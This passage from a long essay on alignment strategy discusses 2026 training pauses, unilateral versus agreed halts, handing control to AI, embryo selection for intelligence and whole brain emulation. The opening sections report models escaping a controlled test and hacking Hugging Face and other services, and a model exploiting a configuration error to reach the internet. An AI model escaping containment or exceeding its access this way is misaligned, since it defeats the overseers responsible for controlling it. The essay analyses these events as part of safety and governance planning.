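The company could also stop for good, let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety research for them to use. This sacrifice would make its warning to governments credible. The rivals might ignore the research, although the roadmap cautions that a leading company has an obvious motive to believe they would. The roadmap describes this option as very unlikely because chief executives will insist on staying ahead.

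### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime.

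OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and that they found weaknesses in almost all of the services it had left connected. The company fixed these weaknesses and now trains its most capable models without internet access.

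Both times, OpenAI itself set the conditions for resuming and tightened security. In August it also strengthened its alignment training and kept the largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Better containment is a sensible response to a breakout, but it leaves almost all of the alignment research to do.

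The two training pauses totaled 25 days. That is enough time for about two years of research at the current pace if the compression factor is 30, or 50 days of research if it is 2. Both figures are generous, because the September pause also covered the use of frontier models inside the company, apart from work such as the attacks on its own systems. Such a pause gives alignment researchers more time but takes away the AI systems that would speed up their work. When OpenAI moved its suspended work to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. Planners could write a similar rule in advance and prepare secure systems on which AARs can keep working during a pause.

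AI companies have both made and rolled back commitments to slow or pause development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's August decision as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Six months earlier, Anthropic had rolled back a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring safety cases may delay models for longer than the pauses did.

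These events are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks after an alarming incident, but much weaker evidence about whether it would stop for nine months, with no new incident, while a competitor overtook it.

### Whether to stop alone

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously should stop building superintelligence, its employees should resign, and a country should ban the work, whatever anyone else does. Alexander supports a global pause, but he thinks it probably will not happen. He also thinks that in many of the futures that go well, careful companies manage the risk without a pause, and that they will manage it worse if the careful people have all left.

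thezvi replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "somebody else will do it" is not one. He thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm do help to bring about a pause, and that reasonable versions of SURA probably help on balance even if no pause comes. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that people should prepare for both outcomes because nobody knows which will occur. He also denies that most people worried about AI hold the extreme view Alexander attacked.

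Their disagreement depends heavily on how much safer a careful leader is than whoever would replace it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global agreement, and that an agreement leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe. Without an agreement, the risk is 40% if the careful company leads and 70% if its rival does. Stopping alone would reduce the overall risk only if it raised the chance of an agreement from 10% to more than about 59%. If the risk with the careful company leading were 60%, raising the chance to about 26% would be enough. If the careful company were no safer than its rival, any increase would justify stopping.

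Alexander is optimistic about the careful company, and gave a really good version of the no-pause plan a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, called this "incredibly wild" for a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander had started from his overall estimate of a 25% risk and reasoned that a very good plan would carry a little less than half that risk. He was judging how hard alignment is, and did not calculate how much research would fit into the lead. The roadmap, which does work through a plan with a similar lead, reaches a far gloomier conclusion, although it may assume fewer resources.

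None of this settles what a single employee should do. When one researcher resigns, the company keeps its lead and loses perhaps a thousandth of its staff, so the effect on its safety may be small. So may the effect on public opinion, unless the researcher is well known or has something new to report.

### Plan A: a ten-year delay by agreement

Stopping together avoids most of this dilemma. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for what governments might do with the time. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario,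 Plan A, describes what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that it is not a forecast. In it, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement starts with computer chips. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the few companies making the most advanced chips are all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to those two. The two governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. Most existing chips are hard to hide because they are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors trace the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all existing chips this way.

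After a temporary halt, development continues slowly under joint supervision. The governments steer companies towards improvements that come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, and away from better algorithms, which anyone can copy. AI stays at roughly the level of human experts for years while many people use it to study alignment. Companies also have to publish their research methods. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that each side can then be confident that the other's systems are safe and that the other isn't cutting corners to get ahead. A company that has to share its algorithms also gains much less from racing to find better ones.

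Life would still change enormously. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

For alignment research, the main benefit of more time is the lower speedup factor in the last row of the table. Completing 30 years of work in ten years would require going 3 times as fast, and a chain of dependent steps that takes 25 years at the current pace would need to go only 2.5 times as fast. Researchers would also have time to discover that a widely used test was flawed and replace it before relying on it for a much more capable system.

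The alignment roadmap that accompanies the scenario was written for Plan C. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors confirmed that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than Plan A. He also agreed that it may be very hard to make AI systems wise enough to take over, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully. Plan A therefore gives researchers more time, but it has no roadmap as detailed as Plan C's for how to use it.

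### Objections to Plan A

The agreement might collapse. If it had a 10% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years, and on average it would provide about six of those years. A planner should therefore do the most important research first and not assume that the agreement will still hold in 2039. The supporters of Plan A accept that any agreement will probably break down at some point. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives this as one of their two reasons for rejecting a complete and permanent halt. When a halt ended, the race would resume, possibly in a worse political climate. They value delay only if alignment gets ahead of capabilities during it.

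Their other reason is that no agreement can stop every secret project, and the danger from one grows with time. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, a secret project could have 150,000. Under Plan A, it would be competing with open projects that had far more chips and were still improving. Under a complete halt, it would have no competition and might eventually build superintelligence first.

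Capabilities could also advance without large numbers of chips. Critics of Plan A fear that researchers will discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware, and that the whole world would then learn how to build it because publication is mandatory. These critics would rather restrict the spread of the research. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading systems use have been rare. That record is a reasonable starting point, but the risk is probably higher than it suggests, because AI has a short history and the world has never had so many AI systems searching for better algorithms.

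Other critics think ten years is far too short and would aim for more than 25, which fits the warning from MIRI's Technical Governance Team that the research might take decades. Heavily limiting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly might give 15 to 30 years. Dismantling the factories that make advanced chips would be a more drastic way to get more time. A halt that long would also leave time to produce more capable human researchers, but it would slow the AI researchers, since they run on the same chips. Twenty-five years of research at 1.5 times the current pace equals 37.5 years at the current pace, while ten years at 4 times the pace equals 40. The longer plan is better mainly for people who do not expect to be able to trust AI research, or who think much of the work has to be done in sequence.

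The political objections may be the most serious. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that by 2028 American leaders would have to believe in superintelligence and see it as inseparable from their relationship with China. Most politicians today would treat the two as unrelated. The reader also thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands. A takeover would not necessarily end the delay, but it would give the government the decision to resume.

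### Who takes the decisions afterwards

Plan C ends with a hand-off, and its authors think Plan A probably should too. During 2026 critics began calling this idea "handoverism". According to thezvi, Axios reported that executives at other companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed this. He wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, and compares rule by AI to autocracy, which people have long defended as more efficient. Leike also rejected handoverism.

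Amodei distinguishes governing a society from completing a task such as designing a drug, which AI systems can do without governing. He counts alignment research among the tasks for which AI is extremely useful, but warns that people may not be able to trust the results. In the statement thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that Anthropic does not think Claude could safely build successive frontier models by itself, without real human oversight or understanding of the work.

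The case for handing work over to AI systems is that people will eventually be too slow to follow what is happening. The roadmap predicts that companies that insist on keeping people involved will lose control anyway, gradually and without having checked whether their AI systems deserve trust. It proposes measuring when the systems are ready and then transferring the work deliberately. The transfer would include strategic decisions as well as research, so Amodei's distinction does not remove the disagreement.

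The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can stay in charge if trustworthy AI systems monitor the others and remain more capable than them. He accepts that this will not happen on the present course. It would require limiting the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to do that. thezvi concludes that the only stable alternative anyone has to handing control to AI is not building superintelligence, and that most companies have no real plan. Apollo Research, which also warns about hand-offs, makes the more modest proposal that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

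How much control people can keep depends partly on how much time is available. If people review work at their present speed, 30 years of research can be compressed into one year only if human review takes up less than a thirtieth of the original time. If the research is compressed into ten years, review can take up almost a third. A developer with one year would therefore have to let AI systems do nearly all of the checking, whereas one with ten years could still have people examine the most important results.

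## Raising human research ability

More time does not make researchers more able. If parts of alignment are too hard for today's best scientists, those parts could remain unsolved even after a ten-year delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is our situation, and they suggest using a much longer halt to produce people who can solve problems that nobody can solve now.

### The case for halting and enhancing

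Yudkowsky and Soares set out their plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments would first shut down frontier AI development. Society would then invest in several ways forward that do not depend on AI. The two currently consider enhancing human intelligence the most promising of these.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment has a solution but that people cannot yet tell a real solution from a convincing mistake. Alchemists had the same trouble when they thought they were close to turning lead into gold. The two expect such a mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks could have shown him the effect. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann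 would find correct answers from slight evidence more reliably, and would notice when they were rationalising or overconfident.

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose giving alignment research to AI systems. They argue that a system able to solve problems the best human researchers cannot would be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They think the motives of modestly enhanced people would be much easier to understand, because their brain structure and emotions would be essentially the same as everyone else's. Carlsmith agrees that enhanced people might have human-like values by default, but says that anyone who thinks an alignment MVP could not solve the problem needs to explain why enhanced people would do better. One answer is that his MVP only has to match top human experts, while enhanced people would surpass them. This answer works only if enhancement can produce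 such people, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider very uncertain.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) says he wants many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of 205, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally, so we would expect only one in a population 125 times today's. No IQ test can measure ability that high, so the figure is best read as meaning well beyond anyone alive.

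If such people existed, they would help most with serial and conceptual research, which extra researchers of ordinary ability do little to speed up.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that parents can already buy. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo to read its DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which is a prediction of a trait based on the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents implant the embryo with the highest score. The average gain over choosing an embryo at random is

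expected gain = E(n) × σ

E(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spread σ is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among sibling embryos. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If σ is 4 IQ points, the expected gain is 1.54 × 4, or about 6 points.

The spread depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Brothers and sisters share much of their DNA, so their genetic variance is about half that of the whole population. If r is the correlation between the score and IQ once family differences are removed, then

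σ = 15 × √½ × r

A spread of 4 points therefore needs a correlation of about 0.38, meaning the score explains about 14% of the variance. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* takes 14% as the most that any such score could explain, based on a large study of siblings. It simulates 100,000 families choosing among ten embryos and also finds a gain of 6 points. The scores available at the time explained only 4.9%, which would give a gain of 3.6 points.

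The table applies the formula to four levels of accuracy.

| Embryos | 4.9% of variance explained (σ = 2.35) | 14% (σ = 4) | 20% (σ = 4.75) | 50% (σ = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 points | 4.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

The last column matches the assumption in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which estimated a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. No score was nearly as accurate as this assumption requires. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that the best score of 2016 would give about 3 points.

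Prediction has improved since then. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that in 2025 the company Herasight began selling an IQ predictor, and that the company says selecting embryos with it adds 6 to 9 points. The developers of one commercial score report a correlation of about 0.45 within families, or 20% of the variance, after correcting for the inaccuracy of short IQ tests, and 0.36 before correcting. The correction makes sense because parents are selecting for ability rather than for luck on a short test. The corrected figure suggests that the 14% limit is too low. But the developers have kept the score's construction secret for commercial reasons, so nobody else can fully verify its accuracy.

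### What clinics can achieve

Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic. Gwern puts the median at around five, and the best of them may not survive storage or may fail to implant. When he included these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, the 3-point gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. If today's patients lost the same proportion of the gain, 6 points would shrink to about 1. Young, healthy volunteers would probably produce more embryos and lose less of the gain.

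Accuracy also varies between groups. Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. The commercial IQ score seems to lose less accuracy across ancestries. Its effect was 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59% as large in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian sample was small.

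A gain of 6 IQ points is hard to notice in one person, since someone who takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, gets scores that differ by 8 points on average. The gain matters more for the number of exceptionally able people. Without selection, about 135 in every 100,000 people score above 145. If everyone had been selected as the best of ten embryos, raising the average by 6 points, about 400 would. Embryo selection on a very large scale could triple the supply of people at that level, but it would not produce the people more able than Einstein that the halt-and-enhance plan requires.

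### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

Choosing the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Much larger gains would require several rounds of selection.

*Iterated embryo selection* traces this idea to Carl Shulman in 2009. MIRI's *New Paper* notes that he developed it further with Nick Bostrom while he was a research fellow there. Laboratory workers would do the following:

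1. Collect cells from a varied group of donors and turn them into stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell.
2. Grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells and use them to make embryos.
3. Score the embryos and keep the best.
4. Turn cells from those embryos back into stem cells, and repeat.

Each round replaces a human generation without the wait for children to grow up. After perhaps a dozen rounds, parents would have one of the final embryos implanted.

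The main obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. An egg needs the right DNA and the right epigenetic marks, chemical tags that control which genes are active. tsvibt considers these marks the main bottleneck, since nobody fully understands which ones lead to healthy development or how to put them in place. An older forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first birth from such cells in 2033. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight sees lab-grown eggs as a priority because the small number of embryos limits what selection can do. One developer of enhancement methods wrote in 2026 that engineering embryos was quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, though this is an insider's guess. If such methods were ready in 2040, the first people born this way would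 begin research around 2065.

tsvibt estimates the possible gain by supposing that repeated selection raises an embryo's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. If the correlation between the score and IQ is one third, IQ rises by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With the within-family correlation of the older scores, 0.22, the gain would be 33 points, and with the 0.45 that the commercial developers report, it would be 67.

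All these figures assume that the variants' effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. No living person scores ten standard deviations above the average, and the benefit of each further variant might shrink. Even a 50-point gain leaves the average child well short of tsvibt's goal. If the children varied as much as people do now, about one in 9,000 would reach seven standard deviations above today's average, so the plan would need tens of thousands of families to produce a handful of such researchers.

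### Editing embryos and adult brains

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it does not depend on finding a good embryo among many. But each edit has a tiny effect on IQ. In older notes, Gwern worked out that editing the most influential variant then known would add about half a point. A gain of 50 points would take many more than 100 successful edits, because most variants have smaller effects.

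Editing also requires finding the variants that cause the difference. A score used for selection can include a variant that merely tends to be inherited with the causal one, but editing that variant would achieve nothing. Every edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. SynBioBeta quotes Anomaly as saying that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells selection, which gives him a reason to play down editing, but Gwern's older review also described editing as limited to a few changes at a time.

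Editing adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but it would be much harder because the editing molecules would have to reach billions of brain cells instead of one embryo. Many of the relevant genes act during childhood, and the brain has lost some of its early flexibility by adulthood. tsvibt therefore gives two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, as an optimistic upper limit on the gain. One of the people behind an early proposal for adult editing wrote in 2026 that the proposal had been far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs in both editing and delivery.

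Methods for enhancing adults may also take decades to develop. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from many people's existing DNA and test results, but researchers testing a new treatment on a volunteer may have to wait a year for one result. People might also need years to learn to use any new ability. Researchers can use animals to test whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it improves human reasoning. If developers needed ten rounds of experiments and each took two and a half years, the work would take 25 years, as long as raising and training a child.

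### Brain-computer interfaces

Electrodes in the brain have allowed paralysed people to move a cursor or produce speech. The computer only has to detect what the person already intends to do and carry it out. This is a great medical benefit, but it does not improve the person's reasoning.

Improving thought is a different problem because nobody knows what signals a computer should send back. tsvibt thinks connecting neurons to other neurons, and letting them learn to use the link, may be more useful. Surgeons could join distant parts of one brain with fast artificial wiring, or link two people's brains. He estimated in 2024 that implants had fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. Electrodes at the time killed more neurons than they recorded from, so inserting a hundred times as many could do serious harm.

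Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so it is the easier experiment. The pair could exchange information faster than by talking, but it is not clear that they would solve harder philosophical problems, since two researchers who share a mistaken assumption would still share it after the operation.

By 2026, people planning for advanced AI still expected little from brain interfaces. When a reader asked why *AI 2040* ignored interfaces that might raise ability by three or four standard deviations, a co-author replied that they did not expect interfaces to do so. An engineer could raise these expectations by showing that people with an implant solve new problems that they could not solve with an ordinary computer, since faster typing alone would not be evidence of better thinking.

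### The wait for a new generation

Parents who select an embryo in 2027 would have a child in 2028, who might begin research at 24, in 2052, or at 18, in 2046, if exceptionally able. Both dates are far too late for the plans with windows of a few months or years, and for Plan A's ten-year delay.

In the table below, a halt begins in 2027 and alignment needs another 54 years of research at the current pace, as in the earlier estimate. Existing researchers continue at their present speed until 2052, when enhanced researchers make the whole field three times as fast. The threefold speedup is only a guess.

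| Length of halt | Progress without enhancement | Progress with enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 current-pace years | 5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 |
| 25 years | 25 | 25 |
| 30 years | 30 | 40 |
| 35 years | 35 | 55 |

With enhancement, the field would finish in just under 35 years instead of 54. Even if the new researchers made the field ten times as fast, the total would still be about 28 years, because almost all of that time would be spent waiting for them to grow up.

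Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement mainly because they think people as able as today's may never solve the problem, and only secondarily for speed. If they are right, progress in the middle column would stop at some point, however long the halt lasted, and enhancement could determine whether the problem is solved at all. They say it is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and cannot work during a race. Even after training, enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do the work.

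A halt would have to last that long. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody built a dangerous system anyway, the chance of getting through 25 years would be 28%. At 10% a year, it would be 7%. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay by tsvibt, objected that enhancement would clearly arrive long after superintelligence. The reply was that there is quite a substantial chance of having enough time, and it mentioned brain implants and treatments with signalling molecules as possible faster routes. tsvibt's overview describes such molecules as a way to restore a childlike capacity to learn, but he admits that he has not studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

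Supporters make a more careful argument for starting now. Suppose enhancement would end the danger once it arrived, and work today could make it arrive in 40 years instead of 50. This would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 5 percentage points if the yearly risk is 5%, and by about 1 point if it is 10%. Those are large benefits from a small field. But the argument holds only if the yearly risk stays fairly low for decades. At 30% a year, which is more consistent with AI developers' own forecasts, the benefit is practically zero unless governments first agree to stop AI development.

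### Medical risk and consent

Selecting among ordinary IVF embryos adds little medical risk, since it changes no genes and the parents might have chosen the same embryo by chance. Lab-grown eggs and edited embryos are riskier because some harms might appear only in adulthood. Doctors could follow a first group of children before offering either method widely. If they selected the first embryos in 2027 and waited until those children were 18, the next group would not begin research until about 2071. A programme that avoided exposing many children to unknown harm would therefore need a halt of well over 40 years.

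The children cannot consent to any of this. tsvibt replies that parents could also select for exceptional physical and mental health. That would benefit the child, but it would not amount to consent or justify having children to staff a research programme. The children would also be free to do other things. If one in twenty of those scoring above 145 chose alignment research, 100,000 selected children would provide about 20 researchers at that level, compared with 7 without selection. Adults could at least volunteer for brain editing or implants, and could choose their research problem before the operation.

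### Unequal access and effects on other traits

Rich families would probably use these methods first. Gwern expects that if current IVF patients were the only people who could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. Governments could pay for everyone's treatment, but the scores would still work best for people of European ancestry until researchers collected much more data from other groups. Merchant worries less about a genetic divide than about how embryo screening could reshape social institutions. This concern applies even to methods that barely work, because schools or employers could act on a score that predicts very little.

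Public opinion is another obstacle. In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose sharply. The birth of healthy children after embryo selection might change people's minds too, but selecting for intelligence raises objections that treating infertility did not.

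Genes that raise IQ scores may affect other traits in unknown ways. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a strange result from a British study, in which genetic effects on a person's own cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with effects that seemed to come through the family. Its author suspects hidden errors in the data more than effects that really run in opposite directions, but concludes that scientists understand polygenic scores poorly.

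The evidence on harm is more reassuring. The developers of the commercial score found that American children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and no more signs of autism. Most of these comparisons were between families, so upbringing could explain part of the result. They also covered only the normal range of scores, so they can help parents choosing among ten embryos but are almost no help in predicting the effects of a score ten standard deviations above average. Parents can reduce the risk by selecting for several traits at once, though this usually reduces the gain in IQ.

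### Whether higher scores bring better judgement

The enhancement plan depends on people who recognise their own mistakes, but the available genetic scores predict performance on tests whose questions have known answers. The nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the aether were among the most able people of their time. A more intelligent researcher may find errors faster or just argue better for a mistaken view.

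tsvibt accepts that IQ is a very imperfect measure of the ability he wants, but thinks it is good enough to select on. Supporters of large programmes add that wisdom, curiosity and persistence vary naturally, so if enough people have exceptional intelligence, some will have the other qualities too. This is reasonable if the qualities are fairly common. If only one person in a thousand has the necessary judgement, and it is unrelated to IQ, then 400 people scoring above 145 would probably include nobody suitable.

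Researchers could test the assumption now, without enhancing anyone. They could give people with a range of measured IQs the flawed papers and forecasting questions used to test AI reviewers, and see how well IQ predicts who finds the errors and knows the limits of their own knowledge. A strong relationship up to the highest scores would support the plan, though only within the range tested. A weak relationship would suggest that training in judgement, or better ways to organise research, could achieve more and sooner.

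More able people might also build dangerous AI faster. tsvibt (2025) says in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that several people have raised this concern with him. He argues that enhancement would reduce the risk overall, but he collects reasons to think the opposite in the second part. One argument for his view is that enhancement offers another way to get scientific and economic progress, which would weaken the case for gambling on superintelligence. But a company or government that wanted superintelligence anyway could hire enhanced people too. Even a few of them could do harm, since a single efficient algorithm might undo a halt that relies on controlling chips. The proposal therefore needs a halt that remains effective after enhanced researchers arrive, when breaking it may be easier than today.

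## Running human minds on computers

Children selected as embryos would need about two decades to become researchers. Whole brain emulation would instead copy an adult researcher's brain into a computer.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap for doing this. Their institute had hosted a workshop in Oxford the year before, which according to *Brain emulation roadmap* left social and philosophical questions aside. The work has three steps:

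1. Record the brain's structure and chemistry. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they can use a gel to swell the tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so that a light microscope can show the connections between neurons, and stain it to reveal important molecules. Both methods destroy the brain.
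2. Turn the record into a working model. Software traces every neuron and connection. Programmers give each neuron equations for how it responds to signals and how its connections change with learning. The wiring does not reveal all the numbers in these equations, so scientists also need recordings from living brains.
3. Run the model and test it. Scientists connect it to a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour and brain activity with the original's.

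*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal workings, from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or know that it couldn't. The imitation would be just as unreliable on a research question that the person had never considered.

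### Which brains scientists have mapped and modelled

The table shows the position in late 2025, mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete nervous systems | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete adult brains, male and female | Activity in circuits for feeding, grooming and vision |
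| Young zebrafish | under 1 million | Whole brain imaged, with tracing under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving patterns |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007%, mostly unchecked | No particular person's thinking or behaviour |

The fruit fly models are the most impressive. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a complete wiring map to build one in which every neuron followed the same simple equations, and they adjusted only one number to fit the data. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. However, the model cannot learn, and its main tests concerned two well-understood circuits, for feeding and grooming.

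In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and that separately trained controllers move the legs. Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington then trained a network with a worm's wiring to make a virtual fly walk (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", and Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was not a full copy.

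Other teams have matched the human brain in size. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) explains that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. A German team has since shown that a network the size of the human cortex can run on the JUPITER supercomputer. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* (Tangermann) reports the physicist Thomas Nowotny's objection that matching the brain's size is not enough to make a network a simulation of the brain.

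### What separates a fly from a person

Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the 1980s and now costs about $100 in small animals. To map a human brain for $1 billion, scientists would have to cut that to one cent. Schons estimates, by extrapolating from current equipment prices, that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, suggests about $4 billion, but only if engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes. The images would fill more than 2 zettabytes, at least two thousand times the storage needed for a mouse brain.

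More money would not solve the shortage of recordings from living brains. Scientists can record about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, roughly 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way to record them all. In larger brains, scientists will have to infer most neurons' behavior from their structure and chemistry, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

The biggest gap may be learning. Most models keep the strength of every connection between neurons fixed, so they cannot form new memories. The memo estimates that a human emulation with this limitation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, which would make it useless for research. Scientists would have to learn how connections change over hours and days, but the methods that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so no connection can be examined twice. They could instead grow neurons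 in dishes, stimulate them and examine each at a different time. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need. A million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

A preserved brain may also not contain enough information to emulate it. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, create a successful emulation from a preserved brain's structure. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other invited neuroscientists responded, so the survey may not represent the field well.

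### How much faster an emulated researcher could work

Emulation could shorten serial work directly, because a researcher running at 10 times human speed would finish 25 years of thinking in 2.5.

According to the memo, 5 times human speed is more realistic. The memo estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100 chips just to hold the state of its connections in memory. The emulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At 10 times human speed, each step could take at most 10 microseconds, but updating the neurons alone takes about 11. With more chips, each would have less to do, so 10 times human speed may be possible at a higher price. At 100 times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, which is about how long it takes to send a single message between chips. These figures are rough,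 and much of the arithmetic behind them comes from appendices that Claude mostly wrote.

Running a researcher faster would not speed up experiments or outside review. In the earlier example of a 25-year chain with 20 years of thinking, speeding up only the thinking would cut the total to 9 years at 5 times the speed and 7 years at 10 times. Emulation would help most with purely theoretical problems, such as finding the right concepts for a theory of generalisation.

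Copying would also help. Once an emulated researcher had spent five years mastering a problem, twenty copies could each try a different approach without relearning the subject, though they would all start with the same blind spots. The memo forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so twenty emulations would use about 1% of them.

At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour. Running it continuously for five years at 5 times human speed would produce 25 years of thinking for about $1.75 billion. That is less than a hundredth of what Apollo cost in today's money, and might be a bargain if the work needed one exceptional person to think for that long. For most research it would be a poor use of chips, because the same 20,000 could run more than a thousand copies of a current frontier model. The case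 for emulation therefore depends on work that AI systems cannot do or that people cannot trust them to do.

### Whether emulated researchers would be easier to trust

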